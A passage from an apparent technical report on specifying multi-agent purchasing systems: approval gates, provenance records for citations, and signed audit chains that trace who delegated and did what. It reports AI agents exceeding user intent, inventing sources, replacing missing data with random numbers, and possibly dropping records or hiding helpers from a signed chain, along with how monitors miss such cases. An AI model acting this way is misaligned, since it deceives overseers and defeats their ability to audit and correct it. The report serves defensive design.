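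Fixed rules will not detect a pump of the wrong type. An AI model might, and in Anthropic's study the model's check did far better than people. However, the version in Anthropic's engineering post missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic does not consider it a substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high. It is a good replacement for a prompt that nobody reads, and it can pick out the cases that a person should see. As with Hardt's missions, the fixed limits should still apply to the payment.

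Some actions should have no approver. Claude Code's automated check never approves sending secrets to an outside party, so a user who wants to do this has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally. The switch to account 93 is a good candidate for the same rule, because a manager who sees a familiar supplier and the right amount may well approve it.

> **GATE-3.** The approval service MUST refuse, without asking an approver, any payment to an account not in the company's supplier records. Agents MUST NOT be able to change those records.

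A member of the finance staff then has to phone the supplier and enter the new account by hand. This is slower, but it happens rarely, and it avoids relying on a screen where people usually click "yes".

The company can repeat Anthropic's experiment on its own approvers at the remaining gates. The approval service would occasionally show a manager a false request, such as a payment for a pump that nobody ordered, and record the answer without signing an authorisation. If managers approve most of these requests, the company should replace the gate with a limit.

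## Specifying sources and citations for what an agent reports

The approval screen shows the maintenance manager who the company will pay and how much, but not whether this is the right pump to buy. The purchasing agent chose the pump from a shortlist that the research sub-agent compiled from web pages, which neither the manager nor the purchasing agent has read. If the shortlist contains a wrong price or pressure rating, the manager can approve the payment she intended and still get a pump she can't use.

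### Why sources have to travel with the answer

The deep-search use case that Schott and colleagues published in March 2026 has the same problem on a larger scale. A user gives a goal to an orchestrator, which plans the research but retrieves nothing itself. It delegates over A2A to agents that search, summarise, calculate and check facts. These agents call search engines, document indexes and computing tools over MCP. The orchestrator then writes an answer with citations. Since it never opened the pages it cites, it can cite them correctly only if the other agents' messages identify them.

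Much of this information is lost between agents. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared what each agent in three open-source research systems received with what it passed on. In one system, the final report sometimes cited another agent's notes by their internal numbers, which a reader cannot look up. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 70.8% of sampled sentences in the researcher agents' notes contained a mistake, such as an invented fact or a missing citation, against 3.8% of the excerpts from single pages.

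Hirsch and colleagues then gave AI-Q's orchestrator the excerpts instead of the notes. The share of claims with a supporting citation rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and the share of citations that were relevant rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. The first gain is uncertain because both its figures have standard errors of about four percentage points.

The developer of such a system controls all its agents and can change what they pass on, but the company buying the pump cannot change what another firm's search tool returns. If the tool returns text without the page's address, the sub-agent has no address to cite. Schott and colleagues suggest standardising addresses, hashes, timestamps and citation formats so that research can be verified across vendors, but their March draft does not require it.

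### The record behind one price

In the July taxonomy, Schott and colleagues say a citation should contain the source's address, the time of retrieval, a hash of the content and the relevant excerpt. They also want a combined answer to link to each of its sources, and third parties to be able to check that nobody has altered the cited content since retrieval.

Suppose the research sub-agent asks the search tool for pumps that match the broken one. At 13:12 UTC the tool fetches a supplier's page, which offers the P-310 pump for €1,795 plus €45 for delivery, and returns the text with the page's address. The reply passes through the company's gateway, which saves a copy of the text and creates a source record:

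```json
{
  "source_id": "src-3107",
  "uri": "https://supplier.example/pumps/p-310",
  "retrieved_at": "2026-12-08T13:12:00Z",
  "retrieved_by": "search-tool",
  "view": "full page, not signed in",
  "content_hash": "hash-of-the-saved-text",
  "copy": "https://evidence.company.example/src-3107"
}
```

The sub-agent reads the text and adds the price to its shortlist as a claim linked to that record:

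```json
{
  "claim_id": "clm-12",
  "item": "P-310 pump",
  "total_price": "1840.00",
  "currency": "EUR",
  "includes_delivery": true,
  "calculation": "1795.00 + 45.00",
  "source_id": "src-3107",
  "excerpt": "P-310 pump: €1,795.00. Delivery: €45.00."
}
```

The excerpt is part of the claim because another claim based on the same page, such as one about the pump's pressure rating, would need a different excerpt.

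The purchasing agent receives similar claims about two other pumps and tells the manager that the P-310 is the cheapest of the three. No web page contains that comparison, so the record for it lists the three price claims it depends on, and each of those claims links to a source record.

Before the purchasing agent relies on the price, ordinary software in its application can make four checks:

1. It looks up `src-3107` in the gateway's store, which the sub-agent cannot write to.
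2. It hashes the saved copy and compares the result with `content_hash`.
3. It searches the copy for the excerpt.
4. It compares the claim with the excerpt, including the model of pump and the currency, and repeats the addition.

Software can do the first three exactly. It can also do the fourth easily for a price in a fixed layout, but a person or an AI model has to judge whether the data sheet supports a claim that the pump will fit the old pipework.

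### What a matching hash proves

A hash can only show whether a source's content has changed. People often take a record like this to also settle whether the source existed, whether it supports the claim, and whether the claim is true.

Suppose the search tool is malicious and returns a fake page offering the pump for €900. The gateway saves and hashes the text, the sub-agent quotes it accurately, and all four checks succeed. They show that the gateway received this text and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the page ever existed.

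An independent timestamp would not help much. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes registering a hash with an outside service, such as a blockchain, to prove that data existed by a certain time and is still intact. With the invented page, the company could prove only that the false text already existed at 13:12. Schott and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that hash-based references let recipients verify the provenance of data.

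Invented sources are common enough to need their own check. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested web addresses cited by ten models and research agents, mostly from 2025, and found that between 5% and 18% did not work. They counted a dead address as invented if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy of the page. By that measure, 3–13% of all the addresses were invented. They call this a lower bound, but the archive is incomplete, so some of those pages may have been real. In a further experiment, three models that could test their links before answering cut the share of dead ones to under 1%.

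An agent can still cite a working link to a page it never found. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), a paper on AI agents in the earth sciences, describes a literature review in which 7 of the 21 papers an agent cited by identifier had never appeared in its search results. The developers' software now checks every such identifier against what the agent retrieved. Looking up `src-3107` in the gateway's store does the same for the pump. The lookup catches a source that the sub-agent invented, but to catch one that the search tool invented, the gateway has to fetch the page itself or through a second tool.

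### Pages that change, differ or refuse

A live page often fails to match an old hash for harmless reasons. For example, a new advertisement changes the hash of the whole page even if the price is the same. Hashing only the main text avoids this if both sides extract the text in the same way. If the supplier has changed the price, the hashes will also differ, even though the record was accurate when the gateway made it.

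*Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a format for such records as an extension to A2A and MCP. It requires a checker to reject a citation if the freshly fetched content has a different hash. Because prices change, this rule would discard honest price records along with false ones. It is safer to check the claim against the saved copy and treat a changed live page as a reason to ask for the current price.

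Some pages also differ between visitors. The supplier might show €1,795 to the public and €1,700 to signed-in trade customers, so two honest visitors would get different hashes from the same address at the same moment. The `view` field records which version the tool received, but a checker without the same login cannot reproduce it.

Paywalls and blocks on automated visitors cause a different error, because they can make an existing page look missing to the checker. In one of Rao and colleagues' data sets, 6.6% to 17.0% of addresses, depending on the model, returned a "forbidden" response to their test program. When they audited such addresses with browser software, 99.7% worked. A receiver therefore needs a third result besides "verified" and "rejected", such as "unverifiable" in Kadaboina's format.

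Even a genuine, unchanged page that supports the claim may be wrong. The supplier may have forgotten to update its price, and the record would not show this. Finding more pages may not help. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that agreement among several sources does not necessarily make a claim true. The company can settle the price by asking the supplier's agent for a quote, and it could ask the manufacturer for a test certificate to confirm the pressure rating. The use case should list the claims that need such confirmation.

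### How often citations fail to support the claim

Researchers have tested citations in several ways. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Mao and colleagues (2025) audited AI search engines and research agents statement by statement. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had models write research reports, fetched the pages they cited, and used an AI judge to decide whether each page supported the facts it was cited for. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test, requiring every claim to have an exact quotation that fully supported it without further reading.

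Two studies from October 2026 looked for less obvious errors. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) looked for conclusions stronger than the cited documents justified. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) looked for numbers that an agent had copied correctly but attached to the wrong company, period, unit or quantity.

| Study | Sample | Failure | Rate |
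|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | AI search engines and research agents | Inaccurate citation | 20–60%, depending on the system |
| Onweller and colleagues | 14 models, 130 research queries | Cited page does not support the facts | 23–61% for the leading commercial models |
| Hirsch and colleagues | 3 open-source systems, 20 research tasks | Claim lacks a supporting citation | 41.3%, 71.5% and 92.9% |
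| Zhang and colleagues | 14 models, 222 clinical questions | Claim lacks an exact quotation that fully supports it | 22–87%, depending on the model |
| Singha Roy and colleagues | 7 systems, 4 sets of research tasks | Conclusion is materially stronger than the evidence | 22–93%, depending on system and task set |
| Zhu and colleagues | 3 models, 540 questions about company filings | Correctly copied number or correct sum has the wrong meaning | 5–15%, depending on the model |

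These rates are not directly comparable. Hirsch and colleagues count claims without any citation as failures. Onweller and colleagues count a citation as a failure if their judge is uncertain, and they assume that a citation at the end of a passage covers every uncited sentence before it. Some citations may therefore have been counted as failures because of sentences they were never meant to support. An explicit link from each claim to its source, as in the pump record, removes the need to guess which sentences a citation covers.

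Onweller and colleagues also show that a working link is weak evidence that a claim is supported. For the commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page. But when they allowed longer research by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They varied the limit for only these two models, and both companies have since released newer ones, but the result is a good reason not to treat a long list of sources as a sign of quality.

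An exact quotation is not enough either. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 supplied exact quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but they fully supported only 37.1%. When the researchers searched the text the model had read for better quotations, the figure rose to 85.1%. In most cases, the text contained the evidence but the model had quoted too little of it. For the pump, an excerpt reading "€1,795.00" would be exact but would not show which pump it referred to or whether the price included delivery.

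Zhu and colleagues found the same kind of gap in newer models. GPT-6 Astra reported that an investment group held 256 shares in a company. That number was in the filing, but it was the holding of one member firm, and the whole group held 2,854,645 shares. A check that only searched the source for the number would have found it and accepted the answer. Zhu and colleagues check separately whether the digits match and whether the number means what the agent claims. The pump record allows the same two checks because it has separate fields for the item, currency and delivery terms.

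Agents also cite pages they have not opened. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, although its conclusions were among the least exaggerated in the study. Search results often include a short extract, which may have been enough to support some of the claims. The `view` field should show whether the agent read the full page or only a search extract, so a receiver can ask for the full page when the claim is important.

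The newest of these benchmarks, *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026), graded 360 whole reports from nine systems. Evidence scores ranged from 39.6 out of 100 for Qwen Deep Research to 86.1 for ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-6. These scores measure the quality of sources and support, so 86.1 does not mean that 13.9% of the citations were wrong. The automatic judge agreed with human reviewers less often on evidence (58.75% of comparisons) than on any other aspect of the reports.

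Other automatic checkers have the same weakness. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search, applied two of them to the same 2,000 claims. One found 28.8% of the claims unsupported and the other 11.0%, but only 8.7% were found unsupported by both. A use case should therefore require each support check to name the checker used and keep the checker's verdict separate from the exact checks. The verdict can also be more informative than yes or no. *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* (2026), an entry in a research competition, uses four labels: the source supports the claim, the claim overstates the source, the source only shares the topic, or the source is irrelevant.

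### Formats that can carry the record

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published *PROV-DM*, a general vocabulary for provenance, in 2013. *PROV-DM* describes entities such as a web page or a shortlist, the activities that produced them, and the people, organisations or software responsible. It also defines derivations, which link one entity to the entities it came from. A chain of derivations can be as long as necessary, so it suits the statement that the P-310 is the cheapest of three. However, the company would have to add its own fields for hashes and signatures.

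C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is the standard behind the "Content Credentials" on some photographs and videos. The software that produces a file attaches a signed list of statements about it, including its hash, the edits made to it and the other files used to make it. A manufacturer could sign its data sheet this way. If the company knew which signature to expect, it could then detect a forged copy, even one delivered by a dishonest search tool. An ordinary product page is unlikely to have such credentials, and they show only who signed a file, not whether its contents are true.

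Some interfaces to AI models return citations as structured data. Anthropic's Citations API, mentioned by Onweller and colleagues, gives the exact position of the cited characters in a source document, so a reader can go straight to the passage. This helps within one call to a model, but the application still has to connect the document to a retrieval record and preserve that link when it sends the answer to another agent.

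According to Kadaboina, neither MCP's tool results nor A2A's messages have a standard field for the evidence behind a claim. His proposal adds one and distinguishes measurements, inferences, analogies and citations. The pump's listed price of €1,795 would be a citation, and the total of €1,840 would be an inference from it.

| | W3C PROV | C2PA | Citations API | Pramāṇa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address and time of retrieval | Yes | Not as a standard pair | Document only | Yes |
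| Hash of the content | As an added field | Yes | No | Yes |
| Exact excerpt | As a quotation | Mainly links whole files | Yes, with its position | Yes |
| Links from a combined answer to its parts | Yes | Yes, between files | Only to the documents in that call | Yes, through inferences |
| Signature | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Pramāṇa fits the pump record best, but it is one independent researcher's proposal. MCP software that does not recognise the extension ignores the record, so a company that chooses Pramāṇa has to require its tool and agent suppliers to support it. A company with only a few suppliers could instead agree with them on the fields in the pump record and use PROV's terms for the links.

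### What the use case has to decide

The writer must first specify which claims need a source. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training research agents, has a workable rule for prose: a sentence needs a citation if it introduces a concrete fact, a result, a number, a comparison or an attribution. Introductions and summaries of claims that already have citations are exempt. The exemption for summaries is risky, because the exaggerated conclusions that Singha Roy and colleagues found arise when an agent combines sources. A summary such as "the cheapest of the three" should therefore link to all three prices. For a shortlist with fixed fields, the use case can name the fields that need a source.

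The protocol must also specify how precisely claims are linked to their sources. If the whole shortlist were linked to a list of websites, the manager would have to search them all. Each price and technical value should have its own link, with an excerpt long enough to support the value without the rest of the page.

The company must also decide how long to keep the evidence. The price matters until any dispute over the invoice is settled, while the pressure rating may matter for as long as the warranty lasts. If the company deletes the saved copy and keeps only the hash, it can check the evidence only if someone else has an identical copy. Records of who searched, ordered and approved may need a different retention period.

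Some details should not be sent with the record, such as a login code in the page's address or a confidential trade price in the excerpt. Schott and colleagues suggest replacing sensitive fields with anonymised tokens. The record should show when a field has been removed, so that a receiver does not mistake a redacted excerpt for a missing one. A receiver who cannot see the excerpt cannot judge whether it supports the claim, and must either trust a party that can see it or treat the claim as unverified.

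Two requirements cover the basic case for the pump:

> **SRC-1.** When the search tool returns a page, the company's gateway MUST save a copy and create a source record containing the page's address, the retrieval time and a hash of the copy before it passes the text to an agent. If the gateway cannot save a copy, it MUST state this in the record.

> **SRC-2.** When the purchasing agent's application receives a shortlist, it MUST verify that every price, pressure rating and delivery time links to a source record in the gateway's store, that the saved copy matches the hash in that record, and that the copy contains the excerpt. If a check fails or the application cannot complete it, the application MUST mark the value as unsourced and MUST NOT use it to rank the pumps.

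A tester can submit a shortlist with an invented source number, change one digit in a saved copy, quote a sentence from another page, or delete a copy. The application should mark the value as unsourced in each case. The tester should also submit a genuine excerpt about a different pump. SRC-2 will accept this excerpt because the rule covers only the text's origin, not its meaning, so this test measures how often the separate support check catches the error.

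An unsourced value need not stop the purchase. The sub-agent can search again, or the application can show the manager the value with a warning. The agent must not invent a replacement. *From FAIR to AWARE* describes agents that replaced data from a failed download with random numbers. The developers now require a tool that cannot reach its source to return an explicit failure that names what is missing. For the pump, the shortlist would show "pressure rating: not found", and the manager could phone the manufacturer before approving the order.

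## Specifying the record of who did what

Suppose every value on the shortlist has a source and the manager approves the payment, but the pump that arrives runs on 230 volts instead of the 400 she asked for. The supplier will take the pump back only if the mistake was its own, so the company has to find out who was at fault.

An investigator would want the manager's original request and every subsequent delegation, approval, tool call and change to the request. The manager may have forgotten to mention the voltage, the purchasing agent may have left it out when briefing the research sub-agent, or the supplier's agent may have quoted for the wrong version.

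### Why four logs do not add up

Four organisations took part in the order and the payment, and each keeps a log. The relevant entries might look like this:

| Organisation | Entry in its log |
|---|---|
| The company | 13:31, `agent-7c` called `supplier.example/quotes`, status 200 |
| The supplier | 14:33, customer 20817, quote Q-2291, P-310/230 |
| The accounting firm | 13:56, job 6612 completed for `client-31` |
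| The payment provider | 13:56, €1,840.00 to account 88, sent by `settlement-agent` |

All four entries may be correct, apart from the supplier's timestamp, which is in local time and two minutes fast. But no identifier appears in all of them, and the company has a different name in each system. An investigator can match entries by time and amount, which is guesswork if the accounting firm makes hundreds of payments an hour. None of the entries contains the manager's request for 400 volts or her approval.

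*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes the same gap in payment systems generally. A log typically shows that a payment happened, without linking it to what the user wanted or who approved it. In the paper's example, a traveller asks for a cheap flight. The request passes through the traveller's agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Without linked records, the traveller cannot tell which of the three is at fault.

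The parties have to pass a shared identifier along during the purchase, because collecting the four logs afterwards would not supply links that nobody recorded.

### Four types of record and the context that links them

In Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture, each party records its own actions and passes an "audit context" to the next. The context contains a trace identifier for the whole workflow, the identifier of the preceding record, and the names of the acting party and the party it acts for. It could travel in HTTP headers or an access token. The W3C's Trace Context, which companies already use to follow a request through their systems, could be a starting point, but it has no fields for identity, delegation or permission.

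The architecture has four types of record:

- An interaction record contains what people and agents told one another, such as a request, an approval or a refusal.
- A delegation record shows who gave authority to whom, with what scope and limits.
- An authorisation transition record shows a change in what an agent may do, such as a new grant, a narrower scope, a withdrawal or an expiry. Read in order, these records show which permissions were in force at any moment.
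- An action record describes an operation at the place where it took effect.

For the pump, the records might form this sequence:

| Record | Preceding record | Type | Content | Written by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `int-1` | None | Interaction | The manager asks for a 400-volt pump for at most €2,000. | Approval service |
| `auth-2` | `int-1` | Authorisation transition | The purchasing agent may spend up to €2,000 until 17:00. | Approval service |
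| `act-3` | `auth-2` | Action | The supplier's agent receives a request for a P-310 and quotes for the 230-volt version. | Supplier |
| `del-4` | `act-3` | Delegation | The settlement agent may pay €1,840 for quote Q-2291. | Purchasing agent |
| `int-5` | `del-4` | Interaction | The manager approves the payment. | Approval service |
| `auth-6` | `int-5` | Authorisation transition | The approval is valid until 14:10. | Approval service |
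| `act-7` | `auth-6` | Action | The payment goes out at 13:56. | Payment provider |

The investigator starts at the payment and follows the second column upwards, from the execution to the authorisation, the delegation and finally the manager's intent. The voltage appears in `int-1` but not in the request in `act-3`, so it was lost inside the company, and the supplier quoted for what the agent asked. The records of the research sub-agent's work, which branch off between `int-1` and `act-3`, would show whether the sub-agent or the purchasing agent was responsible.

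Kühlewind and Birkholz describe their sample records as illustrations with placeholder names, and they should not be copied unchanged into a use case. The sample action record identifies the service and the operation but has no field for the parameters or the result. For the pump, it would show that an agent asked to pay, but not the amount or whether the payment succeeded. The draft is also inconsistent about who writes action records. In one passage the agent writes them, while another calls for a record of the request as the service observed it, independent of the agent's account. The use case should require the record of what the service observed, since the agent is the party under investigation.

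The records also depend on every party passing the context on. In a comment on the proposal on an IETF mailing list, engineer Kieran Sweeney asked for guidance on chains in which some hops use API keys or cookies instead of OAuth. Those hops have no OAuth token to carry the context. Headers could still carry it, but anyone who handles the message could alter unsigned headers.

### Attestation and receipts

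A company could rewrite its records once a dispute begins. Kühlewind and Birkholz offer two optional defences, attestation and a transparency log.

Attestation links a record to the party or system that produced it. The weakest form is the producer's own signature. A stronger form, remote attestation, uses hardware that measures which software a computer has loaded and signs the result. A separate verifier then compares the signed measurement with the values it expects. Remote attestation could show that the purchasing agent's application was the approved version when it wrote `del-4`, rather than a copy altered to leave out records. It would not reveal a prompt injection, which leaves the software unchanged.

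A transparency log is a list to which its operator can add entries but from which nobody can remove or change one without detection. Kühlewind and Birkholz rely on SCITT, an IETF design that began with records about software supply chains. Registering `del-4` would work as follows:

1. The company signs the record. SCITT calls the result a signed statement.
2. It sends the statement, or a version containing only a hash of the content, to the log's operator, who checks that the company may register records of this type.
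3. The operator hashes the statement and adds the hash to a tree. Suppose the log has four entries with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄, and `del-4` is the third. The operator hashes *h*₁ and *h*₂ together to get *h*₁₂, and *h*₃ and *h*₄ together to get *h*₃₄. Hashing these two together gives a single value for the whole log, the root.
4. The operator signs the root and returns a receipt, which contains the signed root and the two hashes needed to recompute it from `del-4`, namely *h*₄ and *h*₁₂.
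5. The company stores the receipt with the record.
6. An investigator hashes the record, combines the result with *h*₄ and then with *h*₁₂, and compares the outcome with the signed root. They match only if the record is unchanged.

The check still takes little computation as the log grows. A receipt for a log of a million entries needs only about twenty hashes, because each additional hash doubles the number of entries the tree can hold.

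The receipt proves only that the record existed by a certain time, not that it was true or that the company registered it promptly. Kühlewind and Birkholz want parties to register important records before the records leave the system that produced them, or as soon as the network allows. Each use case should have a time limit instead, because a company that can wait until Friday to register Monday's records can rewrite them in the meantime.

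Kühlewind and Birkholz also state that no auditor with read access to the log can receive an inconsistent version of its history. A receipt alone does not guarantee this. A dishonest operator could maintain two trees, show one to the company and the other to the supplier, and issue receipts that pass the check in both. The company and the supplier would discover this only by comparing signed roots. For users who need protection against such an operator, the draft recommends registering with several logs and checking that they agree.

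That is a complex system for a €1,840 pump. In the September version of the draft, Kühlewind and Birkholz added a simpler alternative, in which each agent has its own store and sends copies of its records to the store of the agent it is dealing with. They note that this requires more trust in the companies that run the agents. But if the records are signed, the accounting firm cannot secretly change a record when the company has a copy. A log is worth the added complexity when the two sides might collude, or when they must convince an outsider such as a regulator.

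### A chain that satisfies B3-10

The records so far show that the request changed, but the purchasing agent wrote `del-4` itself and could have left it out. To address this, Reddy and colleagues' requirement B3-10 calls for a verifiable record of a request and its response as they pass along the chain, with every change attributed to the hop that made it. The removal of a hop must be detectable, and so must any change that no signing hop accounts for.

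The obvious solution is for each party to sign a record that includes the hash of the one before. This is not enough. If the settlement agent wanted to hide the purchasing agent's part, it could discard that record and link its own to the first one, and all the remaining hashes would match. Each record therefore also has to specify who must sign next. The purchasing agent's record might be:

```json
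{
  "trace_id": "pump-7731",
  "hop": 2,
  "from": "purchasing-agent",
  "to": "settlement-agent",
  "to_key": "hash-of-settlement-agent's-public-key",
  "previous": "hash-of-record-1",
  "received": "hash-of-request-1",
  "sent": "hash-of-request-2",
  "signature": "signature-of-the-purchasing-agent"
}
```

The whole chain has three such records:

| Record | Signed by | Next signer or recipient | Request received | Request sent |
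|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approval service | Purchasing agent | The manager's own words | 1: buy a 400-volt pump for at most €2,000 |
| 2 | Purchasing agent | Settlement agent | 1 | 2: pay €1,840 to account 88 for quote Q-2291 |
| 3 | Settlement agent | Payment provider's tool | 2 | 3: the same payment, debited from the company's account |

The settlement agent sends all three records and the agents' public keys with its request. The payment provider's tool needs only the approval service's key in advance, because record 1 identifies the key that must have signed record 2, and record 2 does the same for record 3.

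> **REC-1.** On receiving a payment request, the payment provider's tool MUST verify that the company's approval service signed the first record. It MUST verify that each later record contains the hash of the previous record and is signed with the key specified in that previous record. It MUST also verify that the request each agent received is the one the previous party sent, and that the last record specifies this tool as the recipient and contains the hash of the request the tool received. If a check fails or the tool cannot complete it, the tool MUST NOT make the payment and MUST return an error identifying the first record that failed.

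A tester can try to break the chain in several ways:

| Test | What the tool finds |
|---|---|
| The settlement agent removes record 2 and links record 3 to record 1. | Record 1 requires the purchasing agent's key, but the settlement agent's key signed the next record. |
| The settlement agent leaves out its own record. | The last record is for the settlement agent, and the tool is somebody else. |
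| A relay between the two agents changes €1,840 to €1,940 without signing. | The request received in record 3 differs from the one sent in record 2. |
| The settlement agent changes the amount and signs the new request. | The chain is intact, and record 3 attributes the change to the settlement agent. |

The last result is correct, because B3-10 requires attribution and does not forbid changes. GATE-2 stops the altered payment. In the first two tests, the tool can detect that a record is missing, but not whether an agent deliberately removed it or the agent's software failed to write it.

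B3-10 also covers the response. The tool includes the hash of record 3 in a signed record of the result, and each agent adds its own record as the reply travels back. The approval service can then check that "paid €1,840" came from the payment provider and that neither agent made it up.

Kühlewind and Birkholz plan two representations of a chain. The lightweight one, for headers and ordinary records, is a plain list of names, which does not satisfy B3-10 because any agent could shorten it. The other, inside the access token, is cryptographically protected. They have yet to define how to reconcile the two. They treat auditing as something done afterwards and leave live enforcement out of scope. B3-10 does not specify when a removed hop must be detected. REC-1 puts the check before the payment because the company might not get the money back.

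### What an intact chain leaves open

The chain shows that the purchasing agent received a request for a 400-volt pump and asked the settlement agent to pay for a 230-volt one, but it does not show why. Kühlewind and Birkholz allow an interaction record to include the model's written reasoning where the model exposes it. This may be a useful clue, but the same model generated it, and it may leave out something that influenced the model.

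The purchasing agent could also sign a false statement, for example that the supplier confirmed the voltage by message. The supplier's own record of the conversation, if one exists, is better evidence. The chain also cannot reveal a helper that never signed. For example, the settlement agent could pass the job to an unknown third agent and sign the result as its own work. In a longer chain, an agent could omit the next agent by signing a new record for the one after it.

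Some relevant events may happen outside the protocol. If the manager phoned the supplier and agreed to take the 230-volt model, the investigator will find a perfect chain of records and blame the wrong party. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture cannot help in two related cases, when a service refuses to record what happened and when the operators of all the parts collude.

A missing record in the middle of a sequence is fairly easy to notice. If `del-4` disappears, `int-5` still refers to it, so the investigator can ask who should have it. But no other record refers to `act-7`, so if it disappears, the trail seems to end with an approval that nobody used. The payment provider therefore has to give the company its own copy of `act-7`.

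> **REC-2.** Before it makes or refuses a payment, the payment provider's tool MUST store a signed record containing the trace identifier, the hash of the last record in the chain and the hash of the request. Afterwards, it MUST add the result and the time, sign the completed record and return it with its reply. If the tool cannot store the initial signed record, it MUST NOT make the payment.

The order matters because a tool that wrote its record only after paying could crash in between and leave the payment unrecorded. A tester can cause such a crash deliberately, and can also fill the tool's storage to check that it refuses a payment it cannot record.

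### What the record gives away

The information that helps an investigator also helps anyone who wants to study the company. According to Kühlewind and Birkholz, a context that crosses an organisation's boundary reveals that a workflow exists, roughly how large it is, who took part earlier, and how the parts connect. They note that operators of tracing systems already use such data to profile accounts, and that attackers use it for reconnaissance. A supplier that saw the whole structure of the pump purchase could count the competitors the purchasing agent had asked for a price.

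Reddy and colleagues warn that persistent identifiers let others track an agent across sessions and organisations. They suggest pseudonymous or temporary identifiers that still permit an audit. The chain above can use these because the payment provider's tool checks keys and does not need the agents' real names. The approval service could give the purchasing agent a new key and name for each purchase and keep a list of which agent had them. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose something similar at an organisation's boundary, where a meaningless identifier replaces the list of participants. However, an investigator then needs the company's list, and a company under suspicion can claim to have lost it. Encrypting the list for an independent auditor and depositing it at the time of the purchase avoids this problem.

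Personal data and trade secrets can stay out of the shared record if the parties store the content separately. The log receives only a hash, while the manager's request and the supplier's trade price remain in the company's own store. The company must hash the content with a random value, as with the approval in GATE-2, so that nobody can guess the content from the hash. If the company has to erase an employee's data, it can delete the content and the random value and leave the log intact. However, the hash may still count as personal data under European law if anyone can link it to the employee, and after the deletion the company can no longer prove what the record contained. Each log entry also still shows that an interaction took place at about that time.

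Selective disclosure lets a party prove part of a record without revealing the rest. The approval service hashes each field of the request separately, together with its own random value, and signs the list of hashes. To prove to an arbitrator that the manager asked for 400 volts, the company reveals that field and its random value. The arbitrator hashes them and finds the result in the signed list, without seeing the €2,000 limit. The approval service has to divide the request into fields when it signs, because a party can't later prove part of a field without revealing all of it.

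### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and allow the provider (usually the developer) and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to monitor how the system works. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Other laws, particularly on data protection, may change this period.

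The Act, as adopted in 2024, applies these duties to the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for those uses, and to 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products such as machinery. These dates may have changed since, so they are worth checking against the Act's current consolidated text.

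An agent that buys pumps is unlikely to be high-risk, so the Act probably does not require any of the records in this section. Even for a high-risk system, it does not require different companies to link their logs. Financial law is more relevant to the pump purchase. Kühlewind and Birkholz cite the US Sarbanes–Oxley Act and the EU's payment services directive, PSD2, as reasons a company must be able to attribute a transaction and show that somebody authorised it. Under PSD2, if a customer denies having authorised a payment, the provider must prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately, although a business customer can agree to waive this rule. A provider therefore has its own reason to want the company's signed chain.

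### The IETF's refusal of a session

*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a request to the IETF for a session at its July meeting to form a working group on these records. Birkholz and Pamela Dingle of Microsoft supported the request. Birkholz (2026) circulated the proposed charter in May in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*. The charter covers an architecture, data formats, extensions to protocols such as HTTP and OAuth, and operational advice, but leaves auditing policies and compliance rules to others. Thomas Fossati commented that the work overlapped considerably with four existing groups, and he considered the overlap both good and bad.

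The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July 2026, and its public register lists no reason. Overlap may have contributed, but that is a guess. The same meeting included a session on how agents find one another, so the subject of agents was not the obstacle.

On 7 September, Kühlewind and Birkholz posted the second version of their architecture. They removed "AI" from the title and stated that the design suits any complex chain of delegated software. It is still an individual draft and expires on 11 March 2027. The IETF also has a mailing list for revising the charter with the aim of forming a working group, according to its *Other (not Working Group) email lists*.

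Without a standard, a company that wants these records has to agree on the format with each partner, which for the pump payment means the accounting firm and the payment provider. The contract should specify the fields of the chain, the time limit for registering records, how long each party keeps them, and who may see them in a dispute.

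## Specifying integrity and protection against replay

The signed chain shows the payment provider how the payment of €1,840 came about. If the same request arrives again a minute later, the chain, the token and the manager's approval are still genuine, and the provider could pay again without breaking any requirement so far. Other messages in the purchase have no chain or approval attached, so a party along the route could alter them without anyone noticing.

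Schott and colleagues classify both problems under integrity. They describe replay protection as preventing an attacker from re-injecting valid messages "into a new context". A use case that copied this wording would not cover a duplicate payment in the same context, which can happen without an attacker.

### Where encryption ends

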